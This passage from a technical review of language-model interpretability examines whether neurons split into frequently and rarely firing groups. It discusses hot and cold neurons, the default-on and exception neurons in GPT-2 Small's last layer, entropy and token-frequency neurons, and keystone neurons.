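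Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much the position reveals about whether the neuron fires. If $f$ is the neuron's overall firing rate and $f(p)$ its rate at position $p$, the mutual information over $T = 2048$ positions is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f(p)\log\frac{f(p)}{f} + \big(1-f(p)\big)\log\frac{1-f(p)}{1-f}\right].$$

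Among the neurons with a value above 0.05, ten in the second layer of the 125M model switch on and off at regular intervals along the text, and together they cover every position. The larger models have no such oscillating neurons.

Some positional neurons fire only before or only after a certain point. A neuron that fired at every position after the 200th would have a firing rate of about 90% on full-length texts but carry no information about their wording. A high firing rate is therefore weak evidence that a neuron helps to choose fluent words. The cutoff also excludes neurons that fire very rarely, such as one that fired only at the first five positions, because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the neuron fires.

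### Hot and cold neurons

Engineers sort neurons by firing rate to decide where to store them. A home computer's graphics processor is fast but has too little memory for a large model, while its main processor has more memory but computes more slowly. *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps the "hot" neurons, which fire most often, on the graphics processor and leaves most of the "cold" ones, which fire less often, to the main processor.

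Song and colleagues ran three models on about 1 million tokens of Wikipedia and ranked the neurons by how often they fired. They then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons it took to account for 80% of all firings. One of the models uses ReGLU, a gated block like SwiGLU but with ReLU in the gate.

| Model | Neurons behind 80% of firings, one MLP block | Neurons behind 80% of firings, whole model |
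|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B (ReLU) | 26% | 17% |
| Llama-2-70B (ReGLU) | 43% | 26% |
| Llama-2-70B (SwiGLU) | 69% | 75% |

Every layer has hot neurons by this definition. Even if all neurons fired equally often, it would take 80% of them to produce 80% of the firings. A lower figure shows that firing rates are unequal, but the inequality can come from a smooth distribution as easily as from two groups. These hypothetical layers illustrate the problem:

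| Distribution of firing rates in the layer | Neurons behind 80% of firings |
|---|---|
| All neurons equal | 80% |
| Spread evenly between zero and a maximum | 55% |
| Exponential, with one peak at zero and a tail | 44% |
| Lognormal with a long tail and one peak | 20% |
| Two groups, with 20% of neurons firing on 80% of tokens and the rest on 5% | 20% |

An exponential distribution would give almost exactly the ReGLU block's result of 43%. The SwiGLU block, the closest of the three to current models, has less inequality than a layer with evenly spread rates. Activity is strongly concentrated only in OPT-30B, and a lognormal distribution could account for that too. Song and colleagues describe the pattern as a power law, a distribution with one peak at the low end and a long tail.

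Hot neurons don't necessarily fire on most tokens. In OPT-30B, about 3% of neurons fire on a typical token. If 17% of neurons produce 80% of those firings, a hot neuron fires on about 14% of tokens on average and a cold one on about 0.7%. At most 28% of the hot neurons could fire on half or more of all tokens. In the ReGLU model, 18% of neurons fire on a typical token, and the same calculation gives averages of about 55% for hot neurons and 5% for cold ones. This is closer to what the two-group hypothesis describes.

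The whole-model figures also combine layers with different levels of activity. In each of the first 24 layers of OPT-30B, less than 1% of neurons are active, so these layers contain few hot neurons. This matches the contrast between early and late layers in the 2023 study of OPT, and helps explain why firings are more concentrated across the whole model than in the single block.

Song and colleagues then compared neurons' activity on tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning. The 20% of neurons that fired most often overlapped by more than 90% between tasks, whereas two random selections of that size would overlap by about 20%. So a neuron's firing rate is fairly stable, at least across these tasks. The claim that neurons fall into two groups requires this stability, but the overlap would be the same if neurons had stable firing rates spread smoothly from low to high.

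The most direct support for the first part of the hypothesis is therefore still Pei and colleagues' report of two distinct groups of neurons in Llama-2-7B. Some neurons do fire on most tokens, such as the default-on neurons of GPT-2 Small, but a handful of them in a layer of thousands would not form a second peak in the distribution.

### Why some models lack hot neurons

Zhang and colleagues repeated the cumulative count on the 1.3-billion-parameter models they had trained with four different activation functions and saw no significant sign of hot neurons in any of them. They did find hot neurons in some layers of models with about 7 billion parameters. For example, the top 20% of neurons in the lower layers of a 6-billion-parameter OPT model produced more than 80% of the firings.

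The researchers said they did not fully understand the difference and suggested that the smaller models might not be large enough. But the models differed in more than size. The researchers had trained the small ones themselves on 100 billion tokens, while the larger ones included existing models from other developers.

Dead neurons may also have affected the OPT result, since they are most common in the lower layers. Suppose that 70% of a layer's neurons are dead and that the firing rates of the rest follow an exponential distribution. Then 13% of the layer's neurons would produce 80% of the firings, even if none of them fired on more than a few percent of tokens. A steep cumulative curve can thus come from many silent neurons rather than a few very active ones.

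### Changes in activity from token to token

PowerInfer's overlap figure compares averages over whole datasets, which can hide large changes within a single text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone*, found that about 52% of the neurons initially classed as hot in Llama-2-70B varied in activity as the model ran. With a fixed division into hot and cold neurons, their system ran 1.63 times slower than it would have with an ideal division that changed as needed.

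The two results are compatible. A neuron that fires on nearly every token of dialogue and on nothing else could have an average rate of 30% in several datasets, if dialogue made up about 30% of each. It would rank among the top neurons in all of them but would be inactive for long stretches. The 52% figure covers any neuron whose activity varied, even if it never turned cold.

Liu and colleagues also compared the neurons active on different tokens of the same text. In Llama-13B, the active sets were more than 90% similar for neighbouring tokens, but the similarity fell to 70% once the tokens were more than ten apart. Beyond about 25 tokens, it hardly fell any further.

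Whether the lasting 70% similarity is evidence of a permanent group of active neurons depends on how similarity is defined. If neurons that are off on both tokens count as a match, a layer in which every neuron fires independently on 20% of tokens would have a similarity of 68% by chance. If only active neurons count, a similarity of 70% between distant tokens would mean that neurons with high firing rates produce most of the firings.

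Zhang and colleagues counted only active neurons, and their numbers were much lower. In their small model with ReLU², an activation function that squares the output of ReLU, they measured the share of a token's active neurons that had also been active on the previous token. It was about 5% in layers where 2% of neurons were active, and about 30% in layers where 7% were. If all neurons fired at random with equal frequency, the shares would be 2% and 7%. Either some neurons fire more often than others, or neurons tend to stay active for several tokens in a row. In the second case, every neuron could still have the same firing rate over a large corpus.

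### How many neurons a token needs

In late 2026, researchers revisited sparsity in newer models as part of a dispute about whether individual neurons are understandable. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that they mostly are. In November, Tigges and colleagues published a technical paper that included the experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in which removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9%.

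This model is a mixture of experts. In each layer, a router sends the token to a few blocks with 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the others to zero. They left the shared expert, a block that processes every token, untouched.

The experiment concerns tokens and doesn't show how activity is divided among neurons. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 available neurons fixes their average firing rate at 7.8%, but the 320 could be almost the same neurons whenever the model chooses a particular set of experts, or different ones each time.

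According to the same paper, neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This suggests that strong activations matter most, but these cutoffs would be a poor definition of firing for testing the two-group claim. If the cutoffs were each neuron's own percentiles, every neuron would fire on exactly 6% of tokens, and any difference between frequently and rarely firing neurons would disappear.

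However, the design of such models does create two groups of neurons. In the closely related Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski, the router in each layer picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. Each of these experts, including the shared one, has 512 neurons. If the router used all 256 equally, each would process about 3% of tokens. A neuron that was among the strongest 7.8% on those tokens would then count as active on about 0.24% of all tokens, while a neuron in the shared expert could be active on any token. A histogram of both kinds might well have two peaks, but they would come from the model's design and would not show that ordinary layers develop two groups during training.

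*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, extended the test from Qwen3.6 alone to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which have no router and make all their neurons available on every token. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

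In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
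| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers cover all layers together. In the largest Gemma 3 model, they average about 4,600 of the 21,504 neurons in each layer.

The study shows that the average neuron in a larger model is important on a smaller share of tokens. This is consistent with the two-group hypothesis, because rarely firing neurons can exist only if a model doesn't need every neuron on every token. But it is equally consistent with a layer in which every neuron is important on 21.5% of tokens.

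The trend with size may also depend on the measure. Zhang and colleagues measured the error in each layer's output, whereas inneratom-ai used the loss of the whole model. In Llama-2 models with SwiGLU, Zhang and colleagues found much the same relation between sparsity and error from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only the ReGLU versions became sparser with size.

The reply also revised the figure for Goodfire's model to about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, counting the shared expert's neurons as kept. When the researchers ranked shared and routed neurons together, keeping 12% of them was enough to stay within the same rise in loss. That is still a smaller share than in any of the dense Gemma 3 models.

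### Neurons with more than one role

A neuron can fire for different reasons, and its firing rate combines them all. Tigges and colleagues separated these reasons by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron on a given token and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes", meaning roles rather than peaks in a histogram. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, while some had several. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

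A neuron with several roles would be a problem for the two-group hypothesis. For example, a neuron might fire on 5% of tokens in a common role and on one token in 100,000 in a rare one. It would count as one of the more active neurons in many layers, even though the rare role might be the specific behaviour of interest. Ablating it would disrupt both roles.

Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately and calls them its poles. In his preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

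These shares depend on how many weak activations one includes. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic, but more weakly for sea voyages in general and steam engines. Cammarata is wary of applying the same standard to all neurons and prefers to trust each neuron's natural range. That may help describe a single neuron, but comparing firing rates across a layer requires a common rule.

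Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron with several roles therefore seems to perform them mostly on different tokens. In principle, one could measure a firing rate for each role, which would test the link between rarity and specific behaviours better than a single rate per neuron.

How selective a neuron looks also depends on the text. According to inneratom-ai, expert neurons seem unusually selective only when measured on the tokens that the router sends them, where their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers replaced the router's grouping of those tokens with one from k-means, a clustering algorithm. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so sorting the tokens produced much of the apparent specialisation. The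 researchers had not repeated the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responded to Goodfire by recalling that interpretability is partly meant to explain and anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. Ordinary text contains few such situations. A neuron involved in them could look inactive, or seem to have only a mundane role, in a profile based on Wikipedia.

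### The shape of a single neuron's activity

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at how the activation of individual neurons varies from token to token in Gemma 3 4B. They found distributions with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides, so most activations are weak, but very strong ones are more common than in a bell curve. For one neuron in layer 22, a mixture of Laplace distributions, which have a pointed peak and long tails, fitted better than a bell curve.

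Strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common. The distribution had a single peak at zero, with a tail on each side.

This shape has no natural boundary between firing and not firing. If a neuron's activations followed a single Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it would fire on 49% of tokens with a threshold of 0.5, 24% with a threshold of 1 and 1.4% with a threshold of 3. But for the GPT-2 neuron with two peaks, a threshold between the peaks would separate two levels of activity.

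With heavy tails, firing rates can also be very unequal without the neurons forming distinct groups. If the threshold is still 3, a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.5 would fire on 0.02% of tokens, and one with a standard deviation of 2 would fire on 12%. A fourfold difference in spread would produce a nearly 600-fold difference in firing rate. If the spreads varied smoothly across a layer, the cumulative curve could look much like PowerInfer's.

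An exploratory forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, describes activity in the older Gemma-2-2B as highly distributed, with neurons above the post's threshold 10–25% of the time. If that range applies to individual neurons, none of them fires on most tokens, but if it describes averages over many neurons, a group of them still could.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the weights of each transcoder feature with those of the most similar neuron, and found two clusters among the features rather than among the neurons. Some features matched a neuron closely, and most of the others matched none. In one transcoder about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, the close matches made up 8.9% of the features but produced 63.8% of all feature firings.

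The two-group hypothesis predicts that neurons divide this way, into a small, active group and a large, quiet one. But the quiet group here consists of features that don't correspond to any single neuron. Many of these features also changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, so the division may partly reflect how transcoders learn.

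## Default-on neurons and an exception neuron in GPT-2 Small

In two papers from 2026, Balogh describes the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small as having a default state and an exception. Seven of its 3,072 neurons are default-on, meaning they fire on most ordinary tokens but not on unusual ones. Another neuron, N2123, usually fires when those seven do not. Of the known accounts of a single layer, this is the closest to the two-group hypothesis, but it names only 27 neurons.

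### Seven neurons that are usually on

Balogh used three criteria to pick the default-on neurons. Each neuron had to fire on more than 75% of tokens and respond over ten times as strongly to some classes of token as to others. The neuron's output vector also had to point in roughly the same direction as the block's average output on tokens where the default-on neurons agree. The last criterion is somewhat circular, because agreement depends on which neurons are in the group.

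On Wikipedia text, the seven neurons fire on 79% to 91% of tokens, so the tokens on which they don't fire are the informative ones. N2, for example, fires on "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause but not at clause boundaries. N2600 fires on dates, names and currency signs, but rarely on abstract adjectives such as "natural" and "social".

The seven neurons are silent together far more often than chance would predict. If they fired independently, all seven would be silent on about one token in a million. In a sample of 204,800 tokens, they were all silent on 206, or about one in a thousand. They must therefore respond to something in common.

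### What N2123 indicates

In the earlier of the two papers, Balogh counted how many of the seven fired on each of about 500,000 tokens and compared this count with the activity of N2123. He also grouped the tokens by this count and removed the whole MLP block's output on each group to see how much the block mattered there.

| Default-on neurons firing | Share of tokens | N2123 fires | Average length of the block's output | Perplexity increase without the block |
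|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

All three measures fall steadily as more of the seven neurons fire. About 78% of N2123's firings occurred on the 15% of tokens where at most three of the seven were active.

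None of 1,000 random sets of neurons matched this gradient. It was also absent in a GPT-2 with untrained weights, where N2123's firing rate varied by less than 2 percentage points between levels, so training evidently produced it. The comparison with random sets is less demanding than it sounds, though, because Balogh had chosen the seven neurons for their distinctive behaviour.

N2123 indicates which state the block is in but doesn't control it. Zeroing it changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level of agreement, and forcing it on when the seven agreed had no measurable effect. Balogh compares it to a vote counter, whose removal would not change the election's result.

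The default-on neurons may not control anything either. The ablations remove the whole block, N2123, or the groups described below, but not the seven default-on neurons alone. So they can't test the second part of the two-group claim, that default-on neurons keep text fluent.

Balogh also tested how much can be predicted from whether neurons fire, without knowing how strongly. The test used eight neurons from the same block, a different set that overlaps with the seven, to predict which tokens were in the top quarter for nonlinear processing, meaning work that a single matrix multiplication could not reproduce. Predictions from on-off patterns were right 79.2% of the time, and those from exact activations 78.8%. Always guessing that a token was not in the top quarter would be right 75% of the time, so neither added much. Exact activations were clearly better for predicting the size of the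 block's output, explaining 36% of the variance compared with 22% for on-off patterns.

### Core, Differentiators and Specialists

In the later paper, Balogh looks at the tokens on which N2123 is strongly active. He sorts 20 neurons, including N2123, into three tiers by how often they fire on those tokens. He then zeroes each tier and measures perplexity on all tokens.

| Tier | Neurons | Firing rate when N2123 is strongly active | Share of the block's output | Perplexity change when zeroed |
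|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 90–100% | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% | 4% | −0.3% |

Each tier's share of output is based on the length of the vector it adds on those tokens. According to Balogh, the Core pushes the prediction towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and", creating a generic starting point. The Differentiators make wrong candidates less likely and help complete words that the tokenizer split into fragments.

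The Specialists respond to text boundaries and have nothing to do with refusal, and OpenAI never trained GPT-2 Small to refuse requests. Zeroing them helps slightly, which Balogh attributes to the fact that they fire where the next word is hard to predict and often push the prediction the wrong way.

The tiers don't sort neurons by how often they fire. With a threshold of 0.1, one Differentiator, N611, fires on 67% of all tokens, while another, N2378, fires on 5.7%. That is close to the 4% for N737, the Specialist that detects paragraph boundaries.

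The five Core neurons fire together so consistently that Balogh treats them as a single unit. For every pair, the tokens on which both fire make up at least 91%, and as much as 99.8%, of the tokens on which either does. The highest figure is striking, but two independent neurons that each fired on 95% of tokens would overlap by about 90% on this measure, so the lower figures are weak evidence of coordination.

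It is also unclear how closely the Core is tied to exceptions. Using the threshold of 0.1, Balogh tested which neurons fire more often when N2123 fires, and the other four Core neurons showed essentially no increase. They may be active on most tokens, whether or not N2123 is.

Zeroing all 20 neurons at once raised perplexity by 2.1%, more than the 1.2% total of the three separate results, so some tiers may partly compensate for the loss of others. In the earlier paper, removing the entire block raised perplexity by 16.9%, which suggests that the roughly 3,000 unnamed neurons provide most of the block's benefit.

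### Why the largest outputs matter least

The Core supplies more than half of the output on these tokens, yet removing it barely changes perplexity. Balogh calls its contribution a constant offset that the residual stream already provides. The average change also combines opposite effects that partly cancel. Zeroing the Core raises perplexity by 2.4% when few default-on neurons fire and lowers it by 0.4% when most do, as happens on most tokens.

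Earlier research on the same neurons gives a more specific explanation. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied what they call entropy neurons, which change how confident a model is but have little effect on which token it favours. Their examples from the last layer of GPT-2 Small include N2123 and N2910, both in Balogh's Core, and N584 and N2378, both Differentiators. Balogh's papers don't cite this work.

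Entropy neurons act through the last two steps before the model makes a prediction. The first, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the 768 numbers in the residual stream and divides by their standard deviation. The second multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to give a score, or logit, for each of 50,257 tokens. About a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions.

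If $r$ is the residual stream with its average removed, and a neuron adds $h$ times its output vector $w$, then, leaving out learned constants,

$$\text{logits} = \frac{W_U(r+hw)}{\sigma(r+hw)} \approx \frac{W_U r}{\sigma(r+hw)},$$

because $W_U w$ is close to zero. The neuron's vector disappears from the numerator but still increases the standard deviation $\sigma$, which shrinks every logit by the same factor.

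If a neuron adds a vector half as long as $r$ and at right angles to it, the total becomes about 12% longer. A 4-logit lead of the top token over the second then shrinks to about 3.6, and the odds between them fall from 55:1 to 36:1, but their order stays the same. A neuron can therefore have a very large output but little influence on which word comes next.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this with mean ablation, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its divisor held fixed. For 100 random neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, about 80% of the effect depended on the divisor being able to change. The figure was similar in Llama-2-7B but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma models.

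Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced the divisor with a constant in one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the models as they went. The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, as expected if these neurons depend on LayerNorm, although fine-tuning changes the other weights too.

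This mechanism casts doubt on some of the tier labels. The tokens that a neuron's output favours are weak evidence of its function if that output hardly affects any logit, so the Core's push towards "the" and "and" may be a minor part of what N2123 and N2910 do. Removing N2378 should change the ranking of tokens if the neuron suppresses particular wrong candidates, but should leave the ranking mostly unchanged if it lowers confidence in general.

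N2378's behaviour on repeated text supports the second account. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident during the repeat, and N2378 becomes much more active. When Stolfo and colleagues limited its activation to its average from the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. N2378 therefore seems to fire rarely but have a general function, a combination that fits neither group in the hypothesis.

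The default-on neurons might work in a similar way, because the average of their output vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with N2123's. If N2123 writes almost entirely in directions that don't affect the logits, much of their combined output must lie in those directions too. They could then affect confidence more than word choice, though Balogh didn't test this.

### Two firing rates for the same neuron

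In the later paper, the firing rate of N2123, the neuron with two reported peaks, falls from 70.9% to 11.3% when the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1.0. The earlier paper reports a rate of 11.3% at a nominal threshold of 0.1.

If only 11.3% of tokens exceeded 0.1 and the same share exceeded 1.0, almost no tokens would fall between those values, and the larger of the two peaks, at 0.3, would not exist.

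The earlier paper may in practice have used a threshold close to 1.0, and the two peaks could then be as the later paper describes. Or it may have counted only positive activations, while the later paper uses absolute values. About 60% of tokens would then have activations between −0.17, the lowest value GELU can produce, and −0.1. The larger peak would lie just below zero, and GELU would have helped create it by mapping a wide range of negative inputs to that narrow band.

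The later paper also counted more of the seven default-on neurons as firing on each token, an average of 5.9 compared with 5.2 in the earlier paper, although both used Wikipedia text. The share of tokens on which none fired fell from 2.3% to 0.1%. A looser definition of firing would explain both changes, so the rates of 79–91% may include tokens on which the activations were slightly negative.

This may be why the papers describe the exceptional tokens differently. In the earlier paper, the default-on neurons are all silent at once mainly on function words such as "a" and "the", and the next token is easy to predict, with a perplexity of 5.4. In the later paper, paragraph breaks and rare word fragments make up 27% of such tokens, and the model is least confident there. Function words and punctuation dominate the tokens on which all seven neurons fire. A histogram of signed activations would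 show which definition separates two real levels of activity.

### Whether the block helps when all seven agree

The papers also seem to disagree about whether the block helps when all seven default-on neurons fire. In the earlier paper, removing the block raises perplexity by 10.1%, so the block improves predictions. In the later one, Balogh finds that the block lowers the average probability of the correct next token by 0.020 and concludes that it is harmful.

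Both results can be true because perplexity depends on the average logarithm of the probability. Take two tokens, one easy to predict and one hard:

| | Easy token | Hard token | Average probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the block | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.255 | 14.1 |
| With the block | 0.46 | 0.013 | 0.237 | 12.9 |

The block lowers the average probability by about 0.019, yet removing it would raise perplexity by 9%, because perplexity depends on relative changes in probability. The block lowers the easy token's probability by 4 percentage points, which is only 8% of its original value, and raises the hard token's by just 0.3 points, which is a 30% increase.

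Entropy neurons would produce this kind of trade-off. Stolfo and colleagues found that N2378 slightly increases the loss when GPT-2 Small is right and prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly gives a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and N2378 activates and reduces the loss. Even a few overconfident mistakes can make up most of an average loss. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL, the median loss on one dataset was 1.09 but the mean was 130, apparently because the model was far too confident on a handful of sequences.

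The block helps on a third measure, whether the correct token ranks first. When all seven neurons fired, the block moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, a net gain on about 5% of those tokens. Balogh reports, with narrow confidence intervals, that the block switches from helpful to harmful once at least five of the seven fire. This switch occurs in average probability, but the block improved perplexity at every level of agreement.

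Balogh suggests skipping the block whenever all seven neurons fire, which would save computation and raise the average probability of the correct token. According to the earlier paper's figures, it would also raise perplexity on those tokens by about 10%, so whether skipping the block improves predictions depends on the measure used.

### How far the account extends

All this evidence comes from running encyclopedia text through one small model released in 2019, and most of it concerns a single layer. The earlier paper describes simpler versions of the pattern in some other layers, such as layer 8, which has three default-on neurons and an exception neuron. Layers 4 to 6 do not have the pattern.

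The later paper argues that the full structure exists only in the last layer, but the search behind this claim was not sensitive enough to establish it. Balogh automatically searched each of the 12 layers for neurons that fire together. In the last layer, the best pair the search found had 12% overlap, even though the Core includes a pair with 99.8% overlap. A search that missed this known structure could also have missed similar structures in the other layers.

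Attempts to find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and Large were even less informative. Balogh looked at neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, but the models were trained separately, so neuron 2123 in one has no particular relation to neuron 2123 in another. In Medium, he also examined layer 11 of 24, although he predicts the structure should appear in the last layer. The weak or absent gradients in these models therefore neither confirm nor refute his prediction.

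*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) partly supports treating the last layer as special. Balogh replaced individual MLP blocks in GPT-2 Medium with the linear function that best approximated them. Among the 23 layers tested, replacing the last one raised perplexity the most, by 12.3%, while the smallest increase was 1.6%. But the layer whose replacement raised perplexity the most was not the last one in GPT-2 Large, and it was in the first half of the network in four Pythia models.

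The same study shows that a plausible label can be wrong. In GPT-2 Medium, a token's identity had almost no value for predicting whether it needed nonlinear processing, although this need had at first appeared to depend on whether the token was a function word. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need nonlinear processing in one sample of Wikipedia and checked them in other articles. Of the 149 that appeared again, only 47 still met the criterion, and for 40 the effect had reversed. The correlation between the two samples was 0.04.

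The labels for the default-on neurons and the three tiers have not passed a test of this kind. Balogh assigned them by inspecting the tokens on which each neuron fires most and least, and in the earlier paper he cautions against treating such descriptions as established facts. An independent check could compare the neurons' activity with grammatical annotations on new text. That text should include dialogue or computer code, where a neuron that is on by default in Wikipedia articles might be inactive much of the time.

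## What frequently firing neurons contribute to fluent text

The second part of the two-group claim is that frequently firing neurons keep text fluent. A direct test would rank a model's neurons by firing rate, ablate the top group, and check whether this damaged the text in ways that ablating other neurons did not. The main studies of neurons and fluency chose their neurons in other ways. Balogh did use firing rate as one criterion for the default-on neurons in GPT-2 Small, but never ablated those neurons on their own.

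Studies of fluency neurons measure different things because "fluency" has several meanings. Two of them measure grammar. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model still prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) tests whether the next word keeps its grammatical category. Fluent text also contains familiar phrases such as "each other", and Shilov and colleagues found groups of neurons that complete them.

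A third meaning of fluency concerns probabilities. A well-calibrated model is not overconfident, and it gives common words suitable probabilities when it is unsure. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons that adjust both its confidence and these probabilities. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity, which depends on all of these abilities and on factual knowledge. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) describes neurons that promote common words and punctuation, but its measurements cover only answers to questions.

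| Study | Basis for choosing neurons | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | Output weights and ablation effects | Confidence, loss, distance from corpus word frequencies |
| Ji and colleagues | Average size of activation on four prompts | Benchmark accuracy, perplexity |
| Chen and colleagues | Influence on answers to many questions | Probability of the correct answer |
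| Kong and colleagues | Shape of each neuron's input distribution | Grammar tests, other benchmarks, perplexity |
| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | Influence on the next word, and its link to grammatical category | Grammatical category of the next word |
| Shilov and colleagues | Joint influence on the same predictions | Change in next-token probabilities |

### Neurons that adjust confidence and word frequencies

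Entropy neurons, which include several of the named neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, change a model's confidence through the final LayerNorm. They increase the norm of the residual stream in directions that barely affect the logits, so LayerNorm shrinks every logit by about the same factor and the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons by their weights. Their output vectors were unusually long, yet they changed all logits by nearly the same amount, which has almost no direct effect on the probabilities. Training penalises large weights, so the long vectors had to be useful indirectly.

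In Llama-2-7B, the researchers examined the 1% of directions with the weakest effect on the logits. As in GPT-2 Small, they found a distinct group of neurons that wrote mainly to those directions and acted through the normalisation.

Whether an entropy neuron contributes to fluency depends on how a program chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. A perfect entropy neuron in the last layer preserves the order of those probabilities, so it never changes the text if the program always picks the most probable token. If the program samples instead, the neuron makes unlikely tokens more common. It can change perplexity in both cases.

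Entropy neurons can also have specific triggers. N2378, which lowers GPT-2 Small's confidence when a passage repeats, depends on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Disabling three of these heads reduced N2378's activation during the repeat almost to its level before the repeat. In Balogh's measurements, N2378 fired on 5.7% of Wikipedia tokens and another entropy neuron, N2123, fired on 70.9%, using the same threshold. So neurons that fire less often can also contribute to calibration in this way.

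Token-frequency neurons shift probability between common and rare tokens. The researchers studied them mainly in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. When this model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble the overall token frequencies of that text. If $p_j$ is token $j$'s share of the corpus, the direction in the logits that corresponds to frequency is

$$v_j = \log p_j - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_k \log p_k,$$

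where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Adding $c$ times $v$ to the logits multiplies the odds between two tokens by the ratio of their corpus frequencies raised to the power $c$. If one token is 100 times as common as another, $c = 0.5$ multiplies the odds in its favour by 10, and $c = -0.5$ divides them by 10.

To find out whether a neuron works this way, the researchers mean-ablated it, which changed the logits from $\ell$ to $\ell'$. They then reversed only the part of the change that lay along $v$:

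$$\tilde\ell = \ell' + \frac{(\ell-\ell')\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

If the loss with $\tilde\ell$ is much closer to the original than the loss with $\ell'$, the neuron acts largely by changing the balance between common and rare tokens. Five neurons in Pythia 410M's last layer showed this pattern. Such neurons also appear in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

One of the five, neuron 417, makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This brings the model's predictions closer to the corpus frequencies because the model on average overpredicts common tokens. If "the" made up 5% of a corpus and the model gave it an average probability of 8%, lowering that probability would bring it closer to the true frequency. Like an entropy neuron, neuron 417 makes the model less confident and raises the loss when the model's top prediction is correct.

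These results date from 2024 and cover models with up to 7 billion parameters. They show that some neurons have a general calibrating role, but they do not show that these neurons fire more often than others.

### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues looked for neurons that stay highly active whatever the task. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to include channels in the attention blocks as well as MLP neurons. Their method has four steps:

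1. Give the model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a language other than English.
2. For each prompt, average the absolute value of every neuron's activation over the tokens that the model generates.
3. Keep the neurons that rank near the top of their block on all four prompts.
4. Zero a growing share of these neurons, starting with the most active, and measure performance.

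In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 of about 1.2 million neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. The researchers call these neurons keystone neurons. The method looks for the point at which performance collapses, so the small number of neurons needed is more informative than the collapse itself. Causing the same collapse with randomly chosen neurons required zeroing about 144,000.

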